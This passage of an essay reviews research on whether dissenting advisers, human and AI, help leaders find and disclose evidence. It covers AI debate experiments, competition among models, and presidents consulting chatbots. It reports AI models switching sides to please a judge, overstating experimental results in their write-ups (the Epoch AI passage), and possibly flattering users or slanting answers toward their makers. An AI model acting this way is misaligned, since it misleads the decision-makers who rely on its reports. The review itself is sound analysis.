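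Two other studies examined real disagreement without comparing it with assigned disagreement. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. Each member had only part of the information, so the groups had to pool what their members knew to identify the best candidate. The researchers concluded that disagreement before the discussion improves the decision, whereas Stasser and Titus had found no benefit from it in a similar study in 1985. In *Group-level integrative complexity*, Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues tested 12 groups of four students in each of four conditions. Disagreement helped the groups distinguish different perspectives, but it was recapping the discussion step by step that helped them combine those perspectives.

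In these studies the members already held the information, so pooling it is closer to the disclosure half of Che and Kartik's trade-off than to the search for new evidence. Their theory predicts that people who disagree will hide more. A finding that disagreement improves pooling is therefore evidence against that prediction, at least for groups whose members have no strong stake in the outcome.

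The Catholic Church used both kinds of dissent in deciding whom to make a saint. By Nemeth's account, it introduced an official devil's advocate in 1587 to look for everything negative about each candidate, and abolished the traditional post in 1983. When it considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that he improved its scrutiny of the evidence anyway, but we can't tell from one case with no comparison.

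### Dissent and effort outside the laboratory

Che and Kartik devote one sentence of their conclusion to evidence that US Supreme Court majority opinions are longer when more justices dissent. They give no figures, but a footnote offers the details on request. Epstein, Landes and Posner published a fuller analysis of 446 cases from the 1963, 1980 and 1990 terms in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (2011). The table shows the average number of words in the majority opinion.

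| Dissenting opinions | Cases | All cases | Signed opinions after oral argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 3,362 | 4,308 |
| One | 206 | 4,006 | 5,041 |
| Two or more | 60 | 5,146 | 6,177 |

Important cases attract both long opinions and dissents, so Epstein and colleagues adjusted for the number of later citations, the subject and the term. After these adjustments, a single dissent that the majority did not mention was associated with only 277 extra words among the 335 signed opinions, which could easily be chance. If the majority did mention it, the difference was about 1,000 words. Two or more dissents were associated with about 1,360 extra words even when the majority ignored them. None of the adjustments measures how difficult a case was, so difficulty could still explain part of the pattern.

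Epstein and colleagues explain the extra words without assuming a divided audience. They think the author of the majority opinion revises it to answer the dissenter's points, which takes effort and causes resentment. Judges who foresee this may keep quiet when they disagree. This explanation fits the finding that a lone dissent matters mainly when the majority mentions it. Answering an objection can also persuade readers, so the finding is consistent with Che and Kartik's account but gives no reason to prefer it.

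Opinion length is somewhat related to effort. In a sample of 1,025 federal appeals court opinions, Epstein and colleagues found that judges with heavier caseloads wrote shorter ones. Opinions were about 470 words shorter when judges had 130 cases each rather than 67, and about 1,400 words longer when there was a dissent. But judges write opinions after hearing the case, and a long opinion may contain no more evidence than a short one. Dissents are also an imperfect measure of disagreement. Only about 8% of the appeals cases had one, compared with about 60% in the Supreme Court, and Epstein and colleagues attribute much of that gap to appeals judges' reluctance to dissent.

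Che and Kartik also mention *Davies v. Mann*, in which a court wanted to rule for a negligent plaintiff although precedent was against him. To justify departing from precedent, the court developed the doctrine of "last clear chance", which makes a defendant liable if he had the last clear opportunity to avoid the harm. This is what the theory would suggest, but Che and Kartik chose the case as an illustration, so it cannot show how often courts develop new arguments in this way.

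A study of Wikipedia avoids the problem of length by looking at quality. According to a summary by Heterodox Academy, an organisation that promotes diversity of opinion in universities, Shi and colleagues found that articles with more politically polarised editors were of higher quality. The association was strongest for political articles, weaker for social issues and weakest for science. Polarised teams covered fewer distinct issues on the pages where editors discuss changes, so they do not seem to have gained by raising more subjects. However, editors choose what to work on, and articles that attract both sides may be better because they attract more attention.

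### Language models arguing for and against their own answers

A language model can play devil's advocate without risking its standing among colleagues. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) studied one in groups whose members had unequal power. It examined whether people felt safe, expressed their opinions and were satisfied. These outcomes matter for getting people to reveal evidence, but they don't measure anyone's effort to find it.

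In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model argues better for a position it already holds. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

To measure the models' priors, Carro and colleagues collected 300 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. One asked whether a scientist should continue with a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Each model had to take a clear position in at most 50 words. The researchers asked each model every question five times, took its most common answer as its prior, and then reworded the question to see whether the answer stayed the same. They dropped any question on which even one model changed its answer,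 which left 145.

Before a debate, researchers asked a model which side it would defend and described a judge who would probably hold the opposite view. For a model that had put duty above revenge, for example, they described a vindictive judge who leaned towards vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side that the judge seemed to favour, but rarely switched when the question came without a description of the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they had no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often when they had one.

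The models' instructed goal was to convince the judge, so switching was a sensible way to win. Che and Kartik's adviser would not switch, because he wants the decision-maker to be right and thinks she is wrong. An AI adviser whose prior differs from a leader's will therefore be of little use as a dissenter if its goal is to get her to agree with it.

In the debates, each model took three turns of about 200 words and argued both sides of each question. Carro and colleagues rated the models with Elo, the system used in chess, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. When both debaters wrote their arguments at the same time, o3 was rated +110.7, Claude Sonnet 4 +12.9, GPT-4o −35.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash −88.3. All four had higher ratings when they defended their own earlier answer than when they argued against it, sometimes by a large margin. When the debaters took turns,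 o3 led Claude Sonnet 4 by about 100 points overall, but the two were almost level when each argued for its own answer.

These results may reflect the questions more than the models' priors. As judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of the simultaneous debates on average, whichever model was defending it. If the debaters and the judge tended to favour the same answers, a model defending its own answer would usually also be defending the one the judge already preferred. Having each model argue both sides makes the comparison between models fair, but this problem still affects the comparison between a model's own answer and the opposite one. A better test would use only questions on which the debaters disagreed.

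Carro and colleagues then had GPT-5-chat compare pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's own answer and one against it, without saying which was which. It generally rated the arguments against the model's own answer as clearer and more relevant, and found that they cited more evidence and examples. These arguments were also more likely to attack the opponent. Carro and colleagues suggest that this may resemble human lying, which takes more effort and often produces more elaborate stories, but they doubt how far the comparison holds for AI. The difference may also arise because the unpopular side of a question needs more support.

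An assigned position therefore produced arguments that looked better but persuaded less. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of belief is fairly weak and that they used no human judges. Because the questions had no correct answers, the experiment could not test whether the judge decided well. The debaters also did not have to search for evidence and faced no penalty for effort, so the experiment cannot show whether a model with a different prior would look harder for evidence. A higher rating for evidence meant only that an argument made better use of facts and examples, and the experiment did not check whether they were true.

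## Would AI advisers with different priors inform leaders better?

Heads of government now put questions to AI systems, and two of them were criticized for it in October 2026. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, wanted the heads of two law-enforcement agencies to attend Cabinet meetings. His opponents objected that the agencies might one day have to investigate the president or his ministers. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) reports that Lee answered with a post headed "I asked Gemini". Google's chatbot had told him that excluding the agency heads would contradict the law placing the agencies under the president's authority.

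Opposition politicians then asked Gemini themselves. One asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the agencies' neutrality and got the reply that it could make them look less independent. Another got the reply that regular attendance was inappropriate, and a third accused Lee of obtaining "a biased answer through a biased question". Lee said that he already knew the answer and had cited Gemini only to show that his critics were wrong about the facts, so he used the chatbot to persuade others rather than to learn something himself.

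The second case is President Trump's. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), relying on reports in TIME and TechCrunch, wrote that Trump spent hours questioning Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, during a meeting with Musk in December 2025. He reportedly asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok answered that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many would probably celebrate. Trump ordered the operation a few weeks later. The lawmakers are his political opponents, and according to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), no evidence shows that the chatbot determined the operation. Han's *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026) reported that Trump has confirmed he uses AI but declined to say how.

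In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) fears that AI will repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them with the authority of objective analysis. An AI adviser that started from a different opinion might guard against this. Whether it would also find and reveal more evidence depends on how closely it resembles the adviser in Che and Kartik's model.

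### How far an AI adviser fits the theory

Like Che and Kartik's adviser, some AI models have stable opinions of their own on at least some questions. In Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment, all four models kept their answers to about half of the contested questions when the questions were reworded.

The person who sets up an AI adviser can also give it an opinion. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, put a general belief about a scientific or technological subject into a model's instructions and then asked it to choose between a true and a false claim about that subject. Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly 85% of the time with no added belief, 91% when the belief was true and 13% when it was false. After the model read a debate between the two sides, it chose correctly 93% of the time with a true belief and 8%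 with a false one.

Such a rigid opinion would be a drawback. Che and Kartik's adviser reveals very unwelcome evidence only because it changes his own mind too, so an adviser whose mind never changed would hide almost all the evidence against his view. Gemini 2.5 Pro was somewhat more flexible. Given a false belief, it chose correctly 4% of the time before the debate and 20% afterwards.

Without such instructions, larger models revise their beliefs roughly as the theory assumes. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, had models act as the court in criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. The evidence arrived in three batches, with the most damaging items either first or last. The larger models' beliefs followed Bayes' rule moderately well, and the order of the evidence affected them only partly. Smaller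 models' beliefs were noisier. But the persuasion motive also requires the adviser to expect the evidence to persuade the decision-maker, and to care whether it does.

#### Effort

The theory's case for a dissenter depends on the adviser's effort, which may be where AI and human advisers differ most. A human adviser has to make the effort to search himself, but the leader's office supplies the money and computing time for an AI adviser's search, so her staff can largely decide how much searching it does. If they can, Che and Kartik's second proposition applies: a like-minded adviser is the best choice when every adviser has the same chance of finding evidence.

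In the earlier example, the prior and the signal's noise both have variance 1. Suppose the leader now orders a search that succeeds 80% of the time, whichever adviser runs it. By Che and Kartik's formulas, her expected loss is 0.60 with a like-minded adviser and 0.67 with one whose opinion is 1, because the second hides some of what it finds. When the advisers chose their own effort, the one who disagreed was better for her.

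This is an inference from the theory, and it is weaker where effort is hard to specify. A leader can require a hundred searches but cannot easily require that each be done well. A model might stop at the first source that fits its prior, and a model with a different prior would be less likely to find that source sufficient. The second model might also look in different places, an advantage that Che and Kartik deliberately left out of their analysis. A direct test would give copies of one model different priors, penalize them for each search, and show a decision-maker only what they chose to report.

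#### Withholding

An AI adviser can leave out a finding as easily as a person can, since it writes its own summary. But software can record every search it runs and every page it opens, and few human advisers would accept such monitoring. If the decision-maker's staff read this record, the evidence is close to public, although the record won't show why the model judged a source unimportant. In the worked example, the decision-maker did better with a dissenter when evidence was public, so an AI dissenter whose record is read could serve her better than a human one with the same opinion.

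The leader may also lose the clue that, in the theory, she gets from an adviser's silence. A chatbot that has found nothing useful can still write a fluent page, so she may not notice that it has given her no evidence and that she should be suspicious.

#### Verification

How much of an AI's answer a leader can check depends on the question. Anyone can read the law that Lee cited, and his office stressed that he had only been checking facts about it. Whether agency heads should attend Cabinet is a matter of judgement, and Gemini's answers varied with the question. Nobody could check Grok's forecast about Venezuela until after the operation.

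Joanna Bryson, who writes about AI and policy, points to another difficulty in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026). Even when a chatbot names a source, there is no reason to believe that its answer came from that source. She adds that people can still check whether the source supports the claim, if they set aside the resources to do so. That is enough for Che and Kartik's purposes, because the decision-maker needs to know that the evidence is sound, not how her adviser found it.

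Checking matters because AI models do misreport. The research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method for training AI, and reported in October 2026 that both models had overstated their results in their write-ups. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from a recent method designed by humans, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Epoch AI could compare the write-ups with measured results, but a leader's office often has nothing to measure. House Judiciary Committee Democrats cite a CNN report that the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship after an intelligence report alleged that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials then discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo.

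Where a leader can check neither the evidence nor whether there was any, the theory gives her little reason to want a dissenter.

#### Knowing which way it leans

The decision-maker in the model also knows her adviser's opinion, so she knows how to interpret the adviser's silence. An AI adviser's opinion is easier to learn in one respect, because her staff can ask it the same question hundreds of times, in different words, and see what it tends to answer.

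But a model's leaning may depend on who is asking. Lee and his opponents got contrary answers from the same chatbot, and in Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment, models about to face a judge often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour. The company behind a model can also change its leaning. The House lawmakers note that Musk had Grok altered to stop it giving "politically correct" responses. A leader who does not know which way her adviser leans is like Mezzetti's decision-maker, whom an expert can steer by being vague.

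### Competition among models with different goals

A leader could also consult several models made by different companies. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that a user can get good advice from several AI models even when none of them shares her goals, if her goals are a mix of theirs.

They call this condition approximate market alignment. Write u(a, y) for the value to the user of action a when the facts are y, and Uᵢ(a, y) for its value to model i. The condition holds if there are weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that for every action and every state of the facts

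|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

where ε is the size of the remaining mismatch. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug companies. Each model wants patients to recover but also wants the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug. The numbers here are made up for illustration.

| Value to | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
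| A's model | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B's model | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| C's model | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The three models on average | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The average is exactly 0.1 above the doctor's own value for each drug, so c is −0.1 and ε is zero. The models' biases cancel out, even though no single model has her goals. If C's maker stayed out of the market, the best mix of the other two would leave an ε of 0.075.

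#### Three results

In the first result, each company commits to a way of conversing by releasing a model. The user then talks to all the models and acts on what she learns. If a perfectly aligned model could teach her the best action given everything she and the models know, then in every equilibrium she does as well as she would with that model, to within 2ε.

Any one of the models could switch to telling the doctor everything, and the outcome would be the same whichever of them did so. In equilibrium, this switch has no expected benefit for any model. The doctor's goal is a weighted average of the models' goals, so the switch has no expected benefit for her either. She must therefore already be doing as well as she would if a model told her everything. For example, when A's drug is the best and the other models don't tell the doctor, A's model has an incentive to tell her.

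The second result drops the assumption that a perfectly aligned model could teach the user the exact best action. In each round, she tells each model how good she currently thinks each action is, then chooses among the actions with some randomness, favouring the better ones. If what she knows and what the models know overlap enough, she again does nearly as well as she could with all the information. This guarantee covers the worst case. With two possible actions and a 10% chance of failure, the paper's formula requires about 60 trillion rounds to bring the error in her estimates below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Far fewer might be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't prove that.

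In the third result, she tests the models first and then uses only the one that serves her best, as a government department might before signing a contract. This result requires no assumption about who knows what. If she were doing badly, any model could win her over by offering the advice a perfectly aligned one would give. At least one would have a reason to, because otherwise the weighted average of their goals could not match hers.

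#### Tests of the condition

To test whether the condition is realistic, Collina and colleagues had the model GPT-4.1-mini rate 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS collection, instructing it to judge as an ordinary person would. These ratings stood for the user's goals. They then reworded the instructions a hundred ways to get slightly different sets of ratings, which stood for misaligned models. The best weighted mix of the hundred sets had about 52% less squared error than the best single set. With film ratings from the MovieLens collection, where the target was the average rating by real people, the best mix cut the error by 71% or 75%, depending on whether the weights had to add up to 1.

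Collina and colleagues also used OpinionQA, which contains Americans' answers to Pew surveys and the answers of nine language models. They randomly chose 50 people from each of several surveys and found that the best mix of the models was closer to each person's answers than any single model was.

These tests support the claim that a mix of models can match a person more closely than any single model. But the condition requires a close match for every action and every state of the facts, and the tests measured only average error. A leader may care most about the rare cases in which all the models are wrong together. In the ETHICS test, the same model also supplied the user's goals and the misaligned versions, which probably made a good match easier to find.

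In simulations with five or six models, Collina and colleagues found that the user always did at least as well as the theory predicts. Adding a second model usually brought a large improvement.

#### What the competition results leave out

The models in this theory all have the same information already and don't have to look for it, so the theory covers whether they reveal what they know but not whether they find out more. It therefore covers only half of Che and Kartik's trade-off. When human experts must search for information, having a rival can reduce each one's effort. AI advisers might avoid this loss if the leader's staff set how hard each one searches.

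The theory also assumes that everybody starts from the same prior. The models differ in their goals, but according to Che and Kartik, this gives an adviser no motive to persuade unless he also has a different opinion. The proof relies on the shared prior when it averages the models' expected gains, which makes sense only if they all use the same probabilities. If A's model were sure that drug A was best and B's model were sure that B was, each would calculate its gain from speaking up using its own beliefs, and the average would no longer equal the doctor's gain. The result might still hold, since models that expect the evidence to support them have a reason to reveal it, but it would need another proof.

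#### One model for everybody or one for each user

A government rarely has a single set of goals, and a model that suits the finance ministry may not suit the health ministry. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users. If companies can tailor a model to each user, then in every equilibrium each user does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model that had all the companies' information. This result requires roughly the earlier condition to hold for each user separately.

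If each company must offer the same model to everybody, the guarantee can fail badly. Collina and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which users learn almost nothing useful from the models. A company may withhold information from everyone because it dislikes what some users would do with it. A stronger condition, that each company's goals are a mix of its users' goals, restores the guarantee under some further assumptions. When Collina and colleagues tested both conditions on OpinionQA with demographic groups as the users, the mismatch was about 40% larger under the stronger one.

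This favours a tailored adviser over a public chatbot, but only if the leader can correctly judge how well each model serves her, as the theorem assumes. A model that learns her preferences could also learn what she likes to hear.

### Debates in front of human judges

Two experiments have tested whether people judge better when AI advisers argue against each other. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged claims that experts had already checked against scientific articles, such as one about whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

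In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources the researchers had supplied, and the participant could question either copy. In the other 448, a single GPT-4o consultant argued for one answer, chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the sessions.

| Participants | With two debaters | With one consultant |
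|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Debate helped both groups by about 7 points. Its advantage over the consultant was 15.2 points for mainstream participants and 4.7 for sceptics, though the smaller figure could be chance. Most of the difference came from people who had been right at the start. Among mainstream participants, the consultant talked someone out of a correct answer in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% for the debate. This is the best evidence that a second AI adviser can expose what the first leaves out.

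However, the comparison somewhat favors debate. One of the two debaters always argued for the right answer, while the consultant did so only about half the time. A leader's adviser would normally argue for what it thought was true.

The single-consultant results are more informative about disagreement. When the consultant disagreed with the participant and was right, 75% of participants changed to the correct answer. When it disagreed and was wrong, 51% gave up a correct answer. If people kept responding at these rates, a dissenting adviser would make them more accurate on average as long as it was right in more than about 40% of its disagreements. In the experiment it was right in only 37%, because participants were usually right initially and the consultant's side was random. An AI adviser that dissents only when it has good grounds should exceed 40%, but one that always dissents might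 not.

Only 19% of participants who were wrong corrected themselves when the consultant agreed with them. Participants who stayed wrong also became more confident after hearing a consultant than after a debate, at least among those with mainstream beliefs.

Carro and colleagues ran the second experiment in 2026 with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 people in five conditions. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false general belief about their subject. In the debate, two copies of the model each made three statements of up to 100 words. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. With a single consultant, who again argued for an assigned answer, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

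The gain from debate is unlikely to be chance, but participants started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of the rise may only reflect an unluckily low start. The final 57.6% comes from only about 90 people and is not clearly better than guessing. Groups did better than individuals. When Carro and colleagues combined several participants' answers, giving more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. A leader might therefore do better to have several staff watch such a debate and vote than to watch it alone. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing.

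Weaker AI models did not gain in the same way when they acted as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Rahman and colleagues had been more hopeful about AI judges. Their AI judges, which had human-like profiles, reached 78.5% after debates, compared with 70.1% for people. That figure reflects what the AI judges already knew as well as what they learned, so it does not contradict the later result.

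In both experiments the debaters were copies of one model with assigned sides, so they had the same prior. They also could not choose to search for evidence, because Rahman and colleagues supplied the sources and Carro and colleagues' debaters wrote from what the model already knew. The experiments therefore support having AI advisers argue with each other, but they don't show whether an adviser that actually held a different opinion would look harder for evidence.

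### Shared errors and agreeable models

Consulting several advisers helps only if they do not all make the same mistakes, and AI models may differ less than they seem to. In the MovieLens test, the simple average of the hundred versions was worse than the best single version. If each version had erred in its own direction, averaging should have cancelled much of the error. More likely, all hundred shared a bias, as one would expect from a single model given reworded instructions. A leader who asked one chatbot the same question in a hundred ways would have the same problem.

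Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern with panels of AI judges. Some panels were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and others mixed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers gave some judges on each panel a true general belief about the subject and the rest a false one, then had them discuss each debate before answering. In panels of seven, discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. It lowered the identical panels' accuracy from 50.9% to 48.1%, though this drop could be due to chance. Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference for either kind of panel.

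The discussions also show what can happen to an AI adviser's disagreement. In identical panels of three, judges in the minority changed their answer during the discussion 25% of the time, and judges in the majority 8%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the minority gave way 54% of the time. Being right was little protection:

| Panel | Minority judges with the true belief who gave up the correct answer | Minority judges with the false belief who adopted it |
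|---|---|---|
| Three identical judges | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven identical judges | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The difference between identical and mixed panels was too large to attribute to chance with seven judges, but not with three. The mixed judges also had individual personas, so using different models may not explain the whole effect. Still, a leader who wants AI advisers to keep their disagreements would do well to use different models and collect each one's answer before it sees the others'. It would also be better not to ask them for an agreed recommendation, since forcing a consensus gave the lowest accuracy of any method.

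These judges deferred to other models, and an adviser may also defer to the leader. The side-switching models of 2025 suggest that it will do so readily if it aims to win her approval. An adviser that drops its opinion once it learns hers no longer has a motive to persuade her, and she can infer nothing from its agreement. Not telling the adviser her opinion would help, but an adviser that does not know she disagrees has no motive to persuade her either.

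#### Choosing the adviser who agrees

Even if dissenting AI advisers were better, leaders might not choose them. Suppose a leader is 80% sure that a policy will work, and she consults an adviser that is right three times in four. If it predicts failure, she should still think the policy is 57% likely to work, and therefore that the adviser is probably wrong. She would reach the same conclusion every time it disagreed with her on a question like this. If she judged advisers' accuracy by her own opinion, a model that always agreed with her would have a perfect record.

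Judging advisers by results instead would solve this, but the results of many government decisions come late or never. A single striking success is also a poor test. Trump reportedly came away thinking Grok "ingenious" after exiled Venezuelans celebrated Maduro's capture, but any adviser who thought Maduro unpopular would have passed that test. Collina and colleagues' third result depends on users choosing the model that serves them best. If they choose the one that pleases them most, competition will reward flattery.

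#### Different goals that look like different opinions

Finally, a model may differ from the leader because of what its maker wants, and a difference in goals is usually much less useful to her than a difference of opinion. The House lawmakers raised this worry about Grok because Musk has large business interests in China, one of Maduro's closest allies. Grok's reported answer, if anything, went against those interests, but a single answer is not enough to establish a model's goals.

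Staff could, for example, check whether a model's forecasts err in its maker's favour on questions with known answers. Such a test would detect a bias but not its cause, because a company that trains a model on its own view of the world may unintentionally give it mistaken beliefs that are also profitable. If the bias comes from mistaken beliefs, good evidence should change the model's answer, and the leader can use its disagreement to find that evidence. If the model slants its answers to benefit its maker, she needs a rival model whose maker has different interests.
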